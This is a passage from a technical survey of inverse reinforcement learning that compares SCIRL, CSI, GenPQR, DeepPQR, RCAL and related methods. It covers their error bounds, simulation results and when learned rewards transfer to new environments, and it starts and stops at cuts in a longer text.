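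This matters most when the reward has to predict behaviour under new conditions, which is why economists estimate rewards. Rawat and Rust cite a study of car ownership in Denmark, where the tax on new cars had always been high and had hardly varied. The study estimated car owners' preferences and used them to predict the effects of lower taxes on cars and higher taxes on petrol. Rawat and Rust warn that assuming a known reward for some action is "far from innocuous", since a wrong value can make such predictions wrong even if the model fits past behaviour perfectly.

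For users without such knowledge, Belomestny and colleagues propose the least-squares reward. Of all the rewards that explain the expert, it has the smallest mean square:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\log\pi_E(a|s) + f(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,f(s')\Big)^2\Big].$$

The average is taken over states and actions, with weights that the user chooses. The unknown function $f$ enters linearly, so this is an ordinary least-squares problem with a closed-form solution. The method first estimates the action probabilities by maximum likelihood and then solves the least-squares problem, which requires the transition probabilities.

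The table compares four rewards that make the expert's present behaviour optimal. The least-squares reward uses the expert's frequencies as weights. The last column gives the probability of going right if the two actions swap their effects, so that left tends to lead to B.

| Reward | A, left | A, right | B, left | B, right | Probability of right after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 3.05 | 3.05 | 0.10 |
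| Logarithm of the probabilities | −2.30 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.11 | 0.90 |
| Zero reward for left | 0 | 2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| Least squares | −2.10 | −0.43 | −1.37 | 0.30 | 0.76 |

The expert wants to be in B and would start going left. None of the three learned rewards predicts this. The least-squares reward comes closest because it assigns 1.67 to going right and 0.73 to being in B, but preferring a small mean square is a convention and carries no information about what the expert wants.

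Restricting the reward to a few features can work better than a normalisation. Rawat and Rust describe an estimator that Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller published in 1993. It first estimates the action probabilities. For a reward $\theta^\top\phi$, it then computes the expert's feature expectations $\hat\mu^E$ and fits $\theta$ by maximum likelihood in the model

$$\pi_\theta(a|s) \propto \exp\big(\theta^\top\hat\mu^E(s,a) + \hat e(s,a)\big),$$

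where $\hat e(s,a)$ is the expected discounted sum of future shocks. Apart from the extra term, this is SCIRL with logistic regression as its classifier, 19 years before SCIRL.

In the two-state problem, suppose the only feature marks B. Going right first leads to 0.72 more discounted visits to B than going left, and the future shocks are the same for both actions. The feature's weight is therefore $2.20/0.72 = 3.05$, which is the true reward. The method recovers it because the single feature rules out any reward for the action itself, and in this problem the actions have none.

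### Comparing policies without a normalisation

Every reward that fits the expert gives the same difference in value between any two policies that start in the same state, because shaping adds the same amount to both values. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* states this as Theorem 2. A user who only wants to compare policies can therefore take $\log\hat\pi$ as the reward and skip the normalisation.

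With the logarithm as the reward, always going right has a value of −1.05 and always going left has a value of −23.03, a difference of 21.97. With the reward that assigns zero to left, the values are 21.97 and 0, so the difference is the same. Multiplying it by the temperature of 0.328 gives 7.2 in the original units, which matches the loss in the earlier examples when a learner went left everywhere.

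This result is valuable because the learner's loss under the true reward is a difference between two values, so under the softmax model one can estimate that loss, up to the unknown temperature, from the expert's choices and the transitions. By contrast, the theorems for SCIRL and CSI bound only the expert's loss under the learned reward.

The comparison holds only for the dynamics and discount factor under which the expert made the choices. After the swap in the table, always going left is better by 21.97, but always going right still scores higher under the logarithm by the same amount.

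It also leaves out the shocks. With the logarithm as the reward, the expert's policy has an average value of −3.25, which is 2.20 worse than always going right. The entropy bonus adds 3.25 to the value of the expert's policy, which makes it the best one. If the variation comes from shocks, a learner that always goes right earns more of the measured reward but ignores the reasons the expert sometimes goes left.

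Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, add confidence intervals to these comparisons. Errors in the classifier and the dynamics model bias a plain estimate. The method subtracts an estimate of the leading part of this bias, so the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ trajectories, even if the machine-learning components converge somewhat more slowly. Their framework also covers experts who lose some of their options. On the motorway, one could predict how the driver would behave, and how much value the driver would lose, if the left lane closed and steering left were impossible. The logarithm is enough here too, as long as the remaining actions still have the same effects.

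### How errors reach the reward

GenPQR can go wrong in the classifier or in the regressions, and Theorem 3 treats the two errors separately. Write $R^*$ for the one reward that satisfies the normalisation and explains the expert, $u = \log\pi_E$, and $Q^\nu_{\hat u}$ for the exact solution of the Bellman equation in the third step. Let $\|\cdot\|$ be the root-mean-square over the states in the data and the expert's actions there. Then

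$$\|\hat R - R^*\| \le \sqrt{C_a}\left\{\|\hat Q - Q^\nu_{\hat u}\| + \left(1+\frac{\gamma\sqrt{C_{\text{cov}}}}{1-\gamma}\right)\|\hat u - u\|\right\}.$$

The first term is the error of the regressions, and the second is the error of the classifier. Any guarantee for a classifier or a policy evaluation method can be substituted into the right-hand side.

The two coverage constants play the same role as the concentration coefficient for SCIRL and CSI. $C_a$ is the largest ratio, over states and actions, of the reference policy's probability of an action to the expert's. $C_{\text{cov}}$ is $C_a$ multiplied by two ratios between state distributions. The first compares the reference policy's long-run share of time in a state with that state's share of the data. The second compares a state's share of the next states in the data with the reference policy's long-run share of time in that state.

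In the two-state problem, the softmax expert spends 82 per cent of its time in state B. The table shows how the reference policy affects the factor that multiplies the classifier's error.

| Reference policy | $C_a$ | $C_{\text{cov}}$ | Factor on the classifier's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 10 | 410 | 580 |
| Both actions equally often | 5 | 23 | 98 |
| Always right | 1.1 | 2.2 | 15 |
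| The expert's own policy | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Left is a poor reference action because the expert seldom takes it and seldom visits A, the state it leads to. If the classifier estimates 0.95 instead of 0.9 in both states, its error in this norm is 0.23. With left as the reference, the theorem then bounds the reward error by 130, although the actual error is 0.71. As with SCIRL, the bound is far too loose for a problem this simple.

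These constants are more practical than CSI's coefficient, which depends on the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. The user chooses the reference policy in advance and can estimate its coverage before learning any reward. The expert's most probable action gives good coverage, but it is useful as a reference only if the user knows its reward.

### Nearly deterministic experts

Theorem 4 inserts guarantees for a particular classifier and for the repeated regressions. Without constants and logarithmic factors, and with enough rounds of regression, it becomes

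$$\|\hat R - R^*\| \lesssim \frac{\sqrt{C_a\,C_{\text{cov}}}}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_F + \sqrt{\frac{d_F}{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{p_{\min}}}\sqrt{\frac{d_U}{n}}\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of transitions, $d_F$ and $d_U$ measure the complexity of the regressor and the classifier, $\varepsilon_F$ is the error that remains because the regressor cannot represent every target exactly, and $p_{\min}$ is the smallest probability of any action, true or estimated.

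The last term grows as the expert becomes more predictable. If the rarest action's probability falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the term grows tenfold, and compensating takes a hundred times as much data. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, as SCIRL and CSI assume, $p_{\min}$ is zero and the bound is infinite.

Part of this growth comes from the proof. Training a classifier by maximum likelihood controls the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the estimated probabilities are from the true ones, but the reward depends on the logarithms of the probabilities. The proof of Theorem 4 bounds the mean squared error of these logarithms by $2/p_{\min}$ times the divergence. Belomestny and colleagues bound the same error by $\log(1/p_{\min})+2$ times the divergence. At $p_{\min}=0.001$, these factors are 2,000 and about 9. Their bound can be used in the proof of Theorem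 4 without other changes, and it replaces $1/\sqrt{p_{\min}}$ with the square root of a logarithm.

No proof can remove the remaining difficulty, which is estimating the probabilities of rare actions from limited data. An expert who goes right with probability 0.999 has log-odds of 6.9, and at probability 0.9999 the log-odds are 9.2. A thousand decisions will often be too few to tell these two experts apart, yet the reward for going right is a third higher for the second. If the rare action never appears in the data, its estimated probability is zero and the log-odds are infinite. In practice, users keep the estimated probabilities above some minimum, and that minimum then determines the learned reward for actions the expert avoids.

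The older methods have trouble with experts who often vary their choices. A classifier that picks one action per state must disagree at least 10 per cent of the time with an expert who goes left one time in ten, but in this two-state problem SCIRL's published bound is informative only if the error is below about 2 per cent. An expert who deviates only once in a thousand decisions is easy for a classifier but hard for GenPQR.

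### How fast the error can fall

By Theorem 4, the squared reward error falls in proportion to $1/n$ if the classifiers have fixed complexity and the regressor can represent its targets. Belomestny and colleagues obtain the same rate for the least-squares reward, assuming known transition probabilities and a positive lower limit on the action probabilities. Their data are a single long trajectory, and their bound grows with its mixing time, the number of steps after which the state depends little on where the trajectory started.

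The analysis also covers experts whose action values are smooth functions of $d$ continuous state variables, with a neural network as the classifier. If the action values have $\beta$ derivatives, roughly speaking, the squared error falls in proportion to $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, up to logarithmic factors. With five state variables and two derivatives, the exponent is −4/9, so halving the squared error takes almost five times as much data. A matching lower bound shows that no estimator can achieve a faster rate for all problems of this kind. These rates are for convergence to the least-squares reward, which may be far from the true one.

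Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour get a rate of $1/n$ in the number of trajectories for rewards that are weighted sums of features, in tasks with a fixed number of steps. Earlier results for this approach had given only $1/\sqrt n$. The guarantee covers the divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learner's, and also the squared error of the weights, measured so that errors count for less when they affect behaviour less. It needs no coverage assumption and holds even if none of the candidate rewards explains the expert's behaviour. However, their loss function contains the best achievable soft value for each candidate reward, so minimising it requires solving control problems repeatedly, which classification avoids.

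### Tests against DeepPQR

GenPQR generalises DeepPQR, which *Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020) introduced for problems where a reference action has a known reward. DeepPQR estimates the action probabilities with an adversarial method, where a second network is trained to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's. It then estimates the value of the reference action by repeated regression, using only the transitions in which the expert took that action. The log-odds give the values of the other actions, and a final regression on all transitions yields the reward. GenPQR uses every transition throughout and needs no final regression, because its $Q^\nu$ already includes the average over next states for each action.

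Geng and colleagues applied DeepPQR to the decisions of 11 airlines about which of 1,770 routes between American cities to enter. Not entering a route earns nothing, so it is a natural reference action. The five routes with the highest estimated reward for American Airlines all involved Dallas, its largest hub. When Geng and colleagues raised the number of non-stop competitors in the model, most airlines became less likely to enter, as expected. American Airlines became more likely to enter, which the researchers attribute to factors missing from the data.

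The true rewards are unknown for airlines, so *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* compares the two methods in a simulation adapted from the DeepPQR paper. The simulation has five continuous state variables, five actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and trajectories of ten steps. Both methods used the same adversarial estimate of the action probabilities. The table gives the mean squared error of the reward over 100 random seeds, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

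| Trajectories | Share of steps with the reference action | DeepPQR | GenPQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 ± 0.15 | 0.91 ± 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 ± 0.10 | 0.76 ± 0.08 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 ± 0.07 | 0.60 ± 0.06 |

GenPQR's lead is large when the reference action is rare in the data and small when that action is common, which fits the difference in how the methods use transitions. GenPQR was also about 30 per cent faster.

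A second test used 1,000 trajectories and varied the components. Replacing the adversarial method with ordinary behaviour cloning, which is plain classification, cut GenPQR's error from 0.63 to 0.37 and its running time from 26 seconds to 5. The choice of regressor affected the error even more. With boosted decision trees instead of a neural network, the error was 1.07, worse than DeepPQR's 0.79. The trees had only four rounds of regression and the network had eight, so the comparison between them is not quite equal.

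At this discount factor, up to 43 per cent of the starting error can remain after eight rounds. This is less harmful than it seems because an error that is the same for all states and actions cancels in the final subtraction. In the two-state problem, one round gives the correct reward.

GenPQR's advantage over DeepPQR grew with the number of actions. With 2,500 trajectories, increasing the number of actions from 5 to 40 cut the appearances of the reference action from about 6,400 to 800. DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

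The last test used a normalisation that DeepPQR cannot express. One dataset contained 2,500 trajectories of states and actions without rewards, with 20 possible actions. A second contained states and noisy rewards without actions. In the motorway example, the second might be an insurer's record of the average cost of each traffic situation, with no information about how the drivers steered. Neither dataset alone identifies the reward. The second gives the average reward in each state under the expert's policy. This average can serve as $k$, with the expert's policy as the reference.

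With 100 trajectories in the second dataset, this version of GenPQR had an error of 0.45, about the same as with a zero-reward action as the reference (0.44). With 5,000 trajectories, its error was 0.21, compared with 2.25 for DeepPQR. The error would have been 0.10 with the exact action probabilities and average rewards, so about half of the 0.21 came from estimating these quantities.

The simulated experts followed the softmax model exactly, with the temperature and discount factor that the methods assumed, and the reference action earned zero reward. The tests therefore measure how efficiently each method uses data when its assumptions hold, but not how much less accurate the learned reward becomes when an expert's choices vary for some other reason, such as fatigue or inattention. For example, an expert who makes more mistakes in difficult situations would appear to care less about what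 happens in them.

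## From the learned reward to the learner's behaviour

SCIRL, CSI and GenPQR all return a reward, which the learner must still turn into a policy. The direct way is to solve the control problem for $\hat R$, which is routine when the transition probabilities are known. When they are unknown, the learner needs recorded transitions, and the expert's alone are rarely enough. Piot and colleagues showed this in 2014 on the motorway simulator, with five expert drives of up to 500 steps each. With only the expert's transitions, least-squares policy iteration failed to converge, and the rewards from SCIRL and relative-entropy learning led to poor driving. Adding 1,000 random transitions fixed the problem.

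The learner can also start from the classifier's scores. In CSI, these are the optimal action values for the implied reward, so they are a natural initial estimate for any algorithm that learns action values from experience. A third option is to put the information about the dynamics into the classifier and use the classifier as the policy, which leaves no control problem to solve.

### Penalising the implied reward

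Piot and colleagues took the third route with reward-regularised classification, or RCAL. It trains a score function on the large-margin loss plus a penalty:

$$J(q)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big(\max_a\big[q(s_i,a)+L(s_i,a)\big]-q(s_i,\pi_E(s_i))\Big)+\frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{j=1}^M\Big|q(s_j,a_j)-\gamma\max_a q(s_j',a)\Big|.$$

The first sum runs over the $N$ expert decisions. The second runs over $M$ transitions, which may include random driving, and contains the reward samples that CSI would pass to its regressor. RCAL thus favours scores whose implied reward is zero almost everywhere.

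The penalty gives the classifier information about states the expert never visited. Suppose a random transition leads from such a state to one with a top score of 2.0. At $\gamma=0.9$, the penalty pulls the score of the action taken towards 1.8. Transitions into the first state then extend the effect to the states before it.

RCAL penalises each sample separately, which is stricter than penalising the implied reward. If an action's samples are 0.3 and −0.3 equally often, its implied reward is zero, but its average penalty is $0.3\lambda$. When transitions are random, RCAL therefore also discourages differences in top score between the possible next states.

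Piot and colleagues minimise $J$ by boosting, which builds the score function as a weighted sum of small decision trees. Each round computes which changes to the scores would lower $J$ fastest and trains a tree to approximate them, so the user does not have to choose features. The objective is not convex, so the procedure may stop at a local minimum. Piot and colleagues left the theory to future work. A bound for behaviour cloning applies to RCAL because RCAL outputs a classifier, but the bound does not reflect any benefit from the penalty.

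On the motorway, RCAL with 30 trees did better than the same boosted classifier without the penalty, and the gap was large once random transitions were available. With those transitions, RCAL matched SCIRL's performance approximately and needed less expert data to do so. RCAL also performed best on 100 random problems built to resemble physical systems, though its lead over the boosted classifier was slight with expert data alone. These problems favoured RCAL because all of them had sparse rewards and the planner for the competing methods often failed on the larger ones.

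*RIZE* (2025) traces a central idea of IQ-Learn, a 2021 imitation method, to this work. IQ-Learn also represents the reward through action values and penalises its size, but it uses the soft Bellman equation and a squared penalty.

*Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by the same three researchers as RCAL, formally links the two problems. For fixed dynamics, the inverted Bellman equation pairs every score function with exactly one reward, so finding scores that rank the expert's action strictly first in every state is equivalent to finding a reward under which only the expert's policy is optimal. The paper extends this correspondence using what it calls set-policies, and reports that the resulting algorithms outperform standard methods for both problems.

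The pairing depends on the transition probabilities, so the two problems are equivalent only as long as the environment stays the same.

### Relational CSI: shaping before regression

CSI's regressor may be unable to represent the implied reward, yet able to represent a shaped version of it. Munzer, Piot and colleagues, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Relational Domains* (2015), add a step between classification and regression that looks for such a version. It chooses a number $t(s)$ for each state in the data to minimise

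$$c\Big(\Big\{q(s_j,a_j)+t(s_j)-\gamma\max_a\big[q(s_j',a)+t(s_j')\big]\Big\}_j\Big),$$

where $c$ measures how hard the reward samples are to fit. Their regressor is a decision tree, which can output only a few distinct values, so they use the entropy of the samples as $c$.

CSI's theorem still applies. Adding $t(s)$ to every score in a state changes neither the classification error nor the score range, so it can tighten the bound only by reducing the regression error. But a reward that is easy to fit may not be useful elsewhere. For example, if a classifier gives scores of 1 and 0, setting $t(s)=-1$ everywhere produces a reward of 0 for copying the expert and −1 for any other action.

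Munzer and colleagues tested the method on a world of blocks, whose states are lists of logical facts such as "block X is on block Y". The tasks were to stack all the blocks or to put them all on the floor. The shaping step improved the results with every amount of data they tried.

The tests with different numbers of blocks show how different rewards can fit the same expert. After demonstrations of unstacking five blocks, the learner might reward states with five uncovered blocks, or states with no block on top of another. These rewards agree for five blocks but not for six. Mixing demonstrations with four and five blocks removed the ambiguity. However, the learned reward did no better in these tests than a cloned policy that used the same logical descriptions.

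Munzer and colleagues tested the learned reward by changing the dynamics during learning. The learner used Q-learning, which updates action values after each step of experience, starting from the classifier's scores. After 50,000 steps, they made one block immovable, so any tower had to stand on it. The learner recovered under the learned reward, while the cloned policy kept failing. Recovery was better when the reward was restricted to a tree of depth two instead of four, presumably because the smaller tree has less room to encode the old policy.

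### Coherent soft imitation learning: from a policy to a reward and back

Behaviour cloning gives a reasonable policy quickly, but methods that then learn a reward from scratch tend to ruin it, because the first rewards are close to random. Watson, Huang and Heess, in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023), avoid this by deriving the reward from the cloned policy $\pi_\theta$:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{p(a|s)},$$

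where $p$ is a prior policy, usually one that picks all actions equally often, and $\alpha$ is a temperature. If $\pi_\theta$ were exactly the policy of a softmax expert with this prior and temperature, $\tilde r$ would be the true reward up to shaping, for the reason given in the previous section.

Suppose the cloned policy steers left behind the lorry with probability 0.9 and picks each of the other four actions with probability 0.025. With a uniform prior and $\alpha=1$, the reward is 1.50 for steering left and −2.08 for each other action. In a state unlike any in the demonstrations, a well-designed policy matches the prior, so every action has zero reward.

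At temperature $\alpha$ the cloned policy is already optimal for this reward, so further training would change nothing. Watson and colleagues therefore continue with a lower temperature $\beta$. The soft value of a single decision is then

$$\beta\log\sum_a p(a|s)\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{p(a|s)}\right)^{\alpha/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.5$, this is 0.70 behind the lorry and zero in the unfamiliar state. With $\beta=1$, it is zero in both. Lowering the temperature $\beta$ thus gives the learner an incentive to return to situations where it can predict what the expert would do.

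Watson and colleagues prove that a regularised form of behaviour cloning raises a lower bound on the objective of a standard reward-learning game, in which the reward has to separate the expert from the learner. They do not bound the learner's loss under the true reward. Their method has the same guarantees for optimising $\tilde r$ as the reinforcement learning algorithm it uses. They acknowledge that the quality of the imitation depends on the cloning step.

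In a small problem with several goals, the cloned policy scored 0.200, the improved policy 0.257 and the expert 0.266. In a second problem, with one goal and one forbidden state, Watson and colleagues tested the policies under a random wind that was absent during training. The cloned policy fell to 0.002, while the improved one scored 0.044 and the expert 0.052. On simulated tasks for a robot hand, the method matched or beat behaviour cloning where game-based methods performed poorly. It sometimes succeeded with a single demonstration, which was too little for cloning. But when cloning failed despite many demonstrations, as in a nut-fitting task with camera images, the later training did not fix the policy.

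### A small expert's loss does not protect the learner

Klein and colleagues say CSI guarantees that the expert is near-optimal for the computed reward. SCIRL's theorem gives the same kind of guarantee. Neither guarantee bounds the learner's loss under the true reward.

To see why, let the true reward lie between 0 and 1, and suppose the learned reward is

$$\hat R = c-\delta R_E$$

for some constant $c$ and a small positive $\delta$. This reward is nearly constant, so everyone is nearly optimal for it. The values of any two policies differ by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.01 for $\delta=0.001$ and $\gamma=0.9$. The expert's loss is no larger than that. But the best policy for $\hat R$ is the one that earns the least true reward, however small $\delta$ is. We can make the expert's loss as small as we like while the learner does as badly as possible.

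Measuring the loss relative to the size of the reward does not help, because the reward can be made large with a shaping term. Adding one that ranges from 0 to 1 means the reward is no longer small, but it does not change any comparison between policies, so the expert's loss is still at most 0.01.

In SCIRL, a good classifier can expose a reversed reward, because with accurate feature expectations that reward would give the expert's actions the lowest scores. If both supervised errors are zero and no actions tie, the learner copies the expert and loses nothing. But if the errors are merely small, the learner's loss can still be large. In the two-state problem, a wrong reward for one action left the expert's loss at 0.04 and raised the learner's to 2.57.

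### A condition that is sufficient

The learner is safe if the learned reward is close to the true one in every state and for every action, up to shaping. Suppose there is a potential $f$ such that the shaped true reward

$$R'(s,a)=R_E(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)f(s')-f(s)$$

satisfies $|\hat R(s,a)-R'(s,a)|\le\varepsilon$ for all $s$ and $a$. Then, in every state,

$$V^{\pi_E}_{R_E}(s)-V^{\hat\pi}_{R_E}(s)\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

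For the proof, note that shaping lowers the value of every policy in state $s$ by the same $f(s)$, so $R'$ can replace $R_E$ on the left. Now add and subtract the values of both policies under $\hat R$:

$$V^{\pi_E}_{R'}-V^{\hat\pi}_{R'}=\big(V^{\pi_E}_{R'}-V^{\pi_E}_{\hat R}\big)+\big(V^{\pi_E}_{\hat R}-V^{\hat\pi}_{\hat R}\big)+\big(V^{\hat\pi}_{\hat R}-V^{\hat\pi}_{R'}\big).$$

The middle bracket is at most zero, because $\hat\pi$ is optimal for $\hat R$. Each of the other brackets is the difference between one policy's values under two rewards that differ by at most $\varepsilon$ per step, so it is at most $\varepsilon(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. This completes the proof.

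If the planner only finds a policy whose value under $\hat R$ is within $\eta$ of the best, the middle bracket can reach $\eta$ and the bound grows by $\eta$. The factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose there is a single state where the expert's action has true reward $2\varepsilon$, the alternative has true reward 0, and the learned reward is $\varepsilon$ for both. A learner that always picks the alternative is then optimal for $\hat R$ but loses exactly $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

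The argument holds even if the expert is not optimal, but checking the condition requires knowing the true reward. Neither classification error nor regression error measures $\varepsilon$, because neither involves the true reward.

### Low average error, high loss

Supervised learning controls average errors, while the condition concerns the largest. The same proof gives a version for averages. Let $\bar\varepsilon$ be the gap between $\hat R$ and $R'$ for the worst action in each state, averaged over the expert's states. Following the regression part of CSI's proof, we get

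$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[V^{\pi_E}_{R_E}-V^{\hat\pi}_{R_E}\big]\le\frac{\bar\varepsilon\,(1+C_{\hat\pi})}{1-\gamma}.$$

The concentration coefficient $C_{\hat\pi}$ makes a small average error dangerous. Suppose the true reward is 1 per step on the road and −0.5 on the hard shoulder. The expert spends one step in a thousand on the shoulder, but a car can move there immediately and stay. The learned reward is correct on the road but gives 1.01 on the shoulder. The average error is only 0.0015, and the expert's loss under the learned reward is about 0.09. But the learner parks on the shoulder permanently and loses 13.5 under the true reward. The bound on this loss is 13.6, which is almost exact.

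In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues proved that this problem is general. A low enough average error on a given data distribution guarantees a low loss, but for any fixed error there are data distributions under which the loss can be high. In the shoulder example, an average error below 0.0015 would have kept the learner on the road. If the expert visited the shoulder one step in a million, that threshold would be a thousand times lower.

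Researchers have also looked for a distance between rewards that predicts this loss. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced one called EPIC and proved an upper bound on the loss from optimising one reward when the other is the true one. The bound falls to zero as the distance does. *STARC* (2023) argues that, under its own definition of worst-case loss, EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound, and proposes distances that give both. In its experiments, these distances also tracked the worst-case loss more closely. Computing any such distance requires the true reward, so these distances can test a method but cannot certify a reward learned from a real driver.

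McKinney, Duan and colleagues point out in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that researchers mostly judge a learned reward by the agent trained alongside it. They found that some of these rewards fail when used to train a new agent from scratch. SCIRL and CSI train no agent while learning a reward, so their rewards are always tested in this harder way.

### Experts who vary their choices

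The nearly constant reward is no longer a counterexample if the expert follows the softmax model at a known temperature, because it would then predict nearly random behaviour, whereas the expert steadily prefers to steer left. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) likewise adds a regulariser to the policy to prevent constant rewards from explaining every possible behaviour.

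Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a bound. Let $d$ be the distance between the learned and the true reward after removing shaping. For softmax experts and some related models, they show that

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}d^2\le\text{expert's loss under }\hat R,\qquad \text{learner's loss under }R_E\le\frac{1}{2\eta}d^2,$$

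where $\sigma$ and $\eta$ are positive constants of the problem, and both losses include the entropy bonus. The learner's loss is therefore at most the expert's loss divided by $\eta\sigma$, which is the implication that fails for experts who always take the same action.

The constants in these bounds can be very large. For softmax experts, $1/(\eta\sigma)$ contains the factor $\exp\big(2R_{\max}/(\tau(1-\gamma))\big)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward the method allows and $\tau$ is the temperature. With $R_{\max}=\tau=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this factor alone is about 485 million, and it grows without limit as the expert becomes more predictable. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that their bounds are for the worst case and may be improvable. They expect similar guarantees to be difficult to obtain in the unregularised setting, which SCIRL and CSI use, unless one restricts the possible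 rewards.

### When a reward carries over

Because the learned reward guarantees so little, copying the expert's policy might be preferable. In 2013, Piot and colleagues compared SCIRL's bound with one for behaviour cloning and concluded that, in theory, estimating a reward only adds errors. But the cloning bound limits the learner's loss under the true reward, while SCIRL's limits the expert's loss under the learned reward, so comparing them cannot show which learner performs better. Both bounds also assume that the environment stays the same. When Piot and colleagues altered the dynamics, SCIRL's rewards led to better performance than a perfect copy of the expert for sparse and state-only true rewards.

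The sufficient condition shows when to expect this. Suppose $\hat R$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward shaped with potential $f$ under the old dynamics. Let $\kappa$ be the most that the probability of any set of next states changes, for any state and action, and let $\Delta f$ be the highest value of $f$ minus the lowest. Replacing the old transition probabilities with the new ones changes the shaping term by at most $\gamma\kappa\,\Delta f$. The earlier proof then limits the learner's shortfall from the best policy in the new environment to

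$$\frac{2(\varepsilon+\gamma\kappa\,\Delta f)}{1-\gamma}.$$

If the potential is 1 in the fast lane and 0 elsewhere, worn brakes that change transition probabilities by at most 0.05 add no more than 0.9 to the loss at $\gamma=0.9$. The logarithm of a softmax expert's action probabilities is a worse case because it is the true reward shaped with the soft value as the potential, so $\Delta f$ is the range of the expert's soft values. A reward transfers well if it contains little shaping or the dynamics change little.

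One way to limit shaping is to allow only rewards that depend on the state alone, since a shaping term usually depends on the action through the next state. This is consistent with the success of state-only rewards in Piot and colleagues' experiments. The restriction works only if actions affect the next state enough, and *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) expresses such a requirement as a condition on the rank of the transition matrix.

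Another way to identify the reward is to observe experts who share it in two environments. A shaping term that leaves behaviour unchanged in one will usually change it in the other. If both policies are known perfectly and the two sets of dynamics satisfy a rank condition, the reward is determined up to a constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the rank condition is not enough with finite data. In their example, the expert prefers one of two states, but its actions have no effect in the first environment and almost none in the second. The rank condition holds, yet the exact reverse of the true reward explains both experts almost perfectly. In a third environment, where actions matter, a learner with the reversed reward leaves the preferred state more often than not.

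To remedy this, they measure the difference between the two environments by an angle $\theta$ between the sets of shaping terms that each one allows. If both experts have a loss of at most $\hat\varepsilon$ under the learned reward, the learner's loss in any environment is at most $\hat\varepsilon/\big(\eta\sigma\sin^2(\theta/2)\big)$. In a grid world with wind from two directions, stronger wind increased the angle, and the learned reward transferred better.

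In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses the environments for the demonstrations. It tries each in turn, then repeatedly picks the one that would reveal most about the still-uncertain parts of the reward. For softmax experts and rewards that are weighted sums of known features, the worst loss across the available environments after $n$ rounds is roughly proportional to $1/n$. The method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

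A reward that transfers in principle must still be estimated, and the estimate will contain error. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of handling this error. The usual method estimates the reward in the old environment and holds it fixed while planning in the new one, so an error in the old environment's Bellman equation causes a proportional error in the new action values. Solving both environments' Bellman equations together cancels this direct effect, although errors from the new environment's data and from the estimated old dynamics remain. A simulation of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory. Like GenPQR, the joint method still relies on a normalisation to choose among the rewards that fit the expert, and a wrong normalisation carries over to the new environment.

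## How the bounds compare with those of imitation and of other reward-learning methods

The theorems for SCIRL and CSI bound the expert's loss under the learned reward. Most imitation learning theorems bound the learner's loss under the true reward, and they define supervised error in different ways, so we need common units to compare the bounds.

From here on, rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and a drive lasts $H$ steps. For a discounted problem, $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$, the sum of the discount weights, so $\gamma = 0.99$ gives $H = 100$. No policy can fall short of another by more than $H$, which makes a bound of 100 or more uninformative at this horizon.

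### Copying the expert with a classifier

Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and a cloned policy disagrees with a share $\varepsilon$ of the expert's decisions. Until their first disagreement, learner and expert drive identically, so the learner meets only states that the expert visits. The probability that the first disagreement comes at a given step is therefore at most the error rate at that step. From then on the learner can lose at most the rest of the drive, which is worth no more than $H$. Adding this up over $H$ steps gives

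$$\text{learner's loss under } R_E \le \varepsilon H^2.$$

For an error of 0.01 and a horizon of 100, the bound is 100, which is the most any policy can lose. According to *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that the quadratic growth in the horizon is unavoidable in general, even with only three states.

A cliff road shows why. In the version in *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), one wrong action sends the car over the edge for good. A learner that drives off at the first decision but would copy the expert perfectly at the other 99 has an average error of one per cent on the expert's drives, yet it loses everything. If the error is at most one per cent at every step, the same sum gives $\varepsilon H(H+1)/2$, or 50.5. A learner with a random one per cent chance of error at each decision loses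 about 37 on this road.

The cloning bound has no concentration coefficient because its proof uses only the expert's states and assumes the worst possible loss after the learner's first mistake, wherever the learner goes next. The classifier inside SCIRL or CSI is a cloned policy, so the bound also applies to it when it is used to choose actions. In the two-state problem, the classifier that went left in A had an error of 0.1. With $H = 10$, the bound on its loss is 10, while its actual loss is 2.57.

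### Experts who vary their choices

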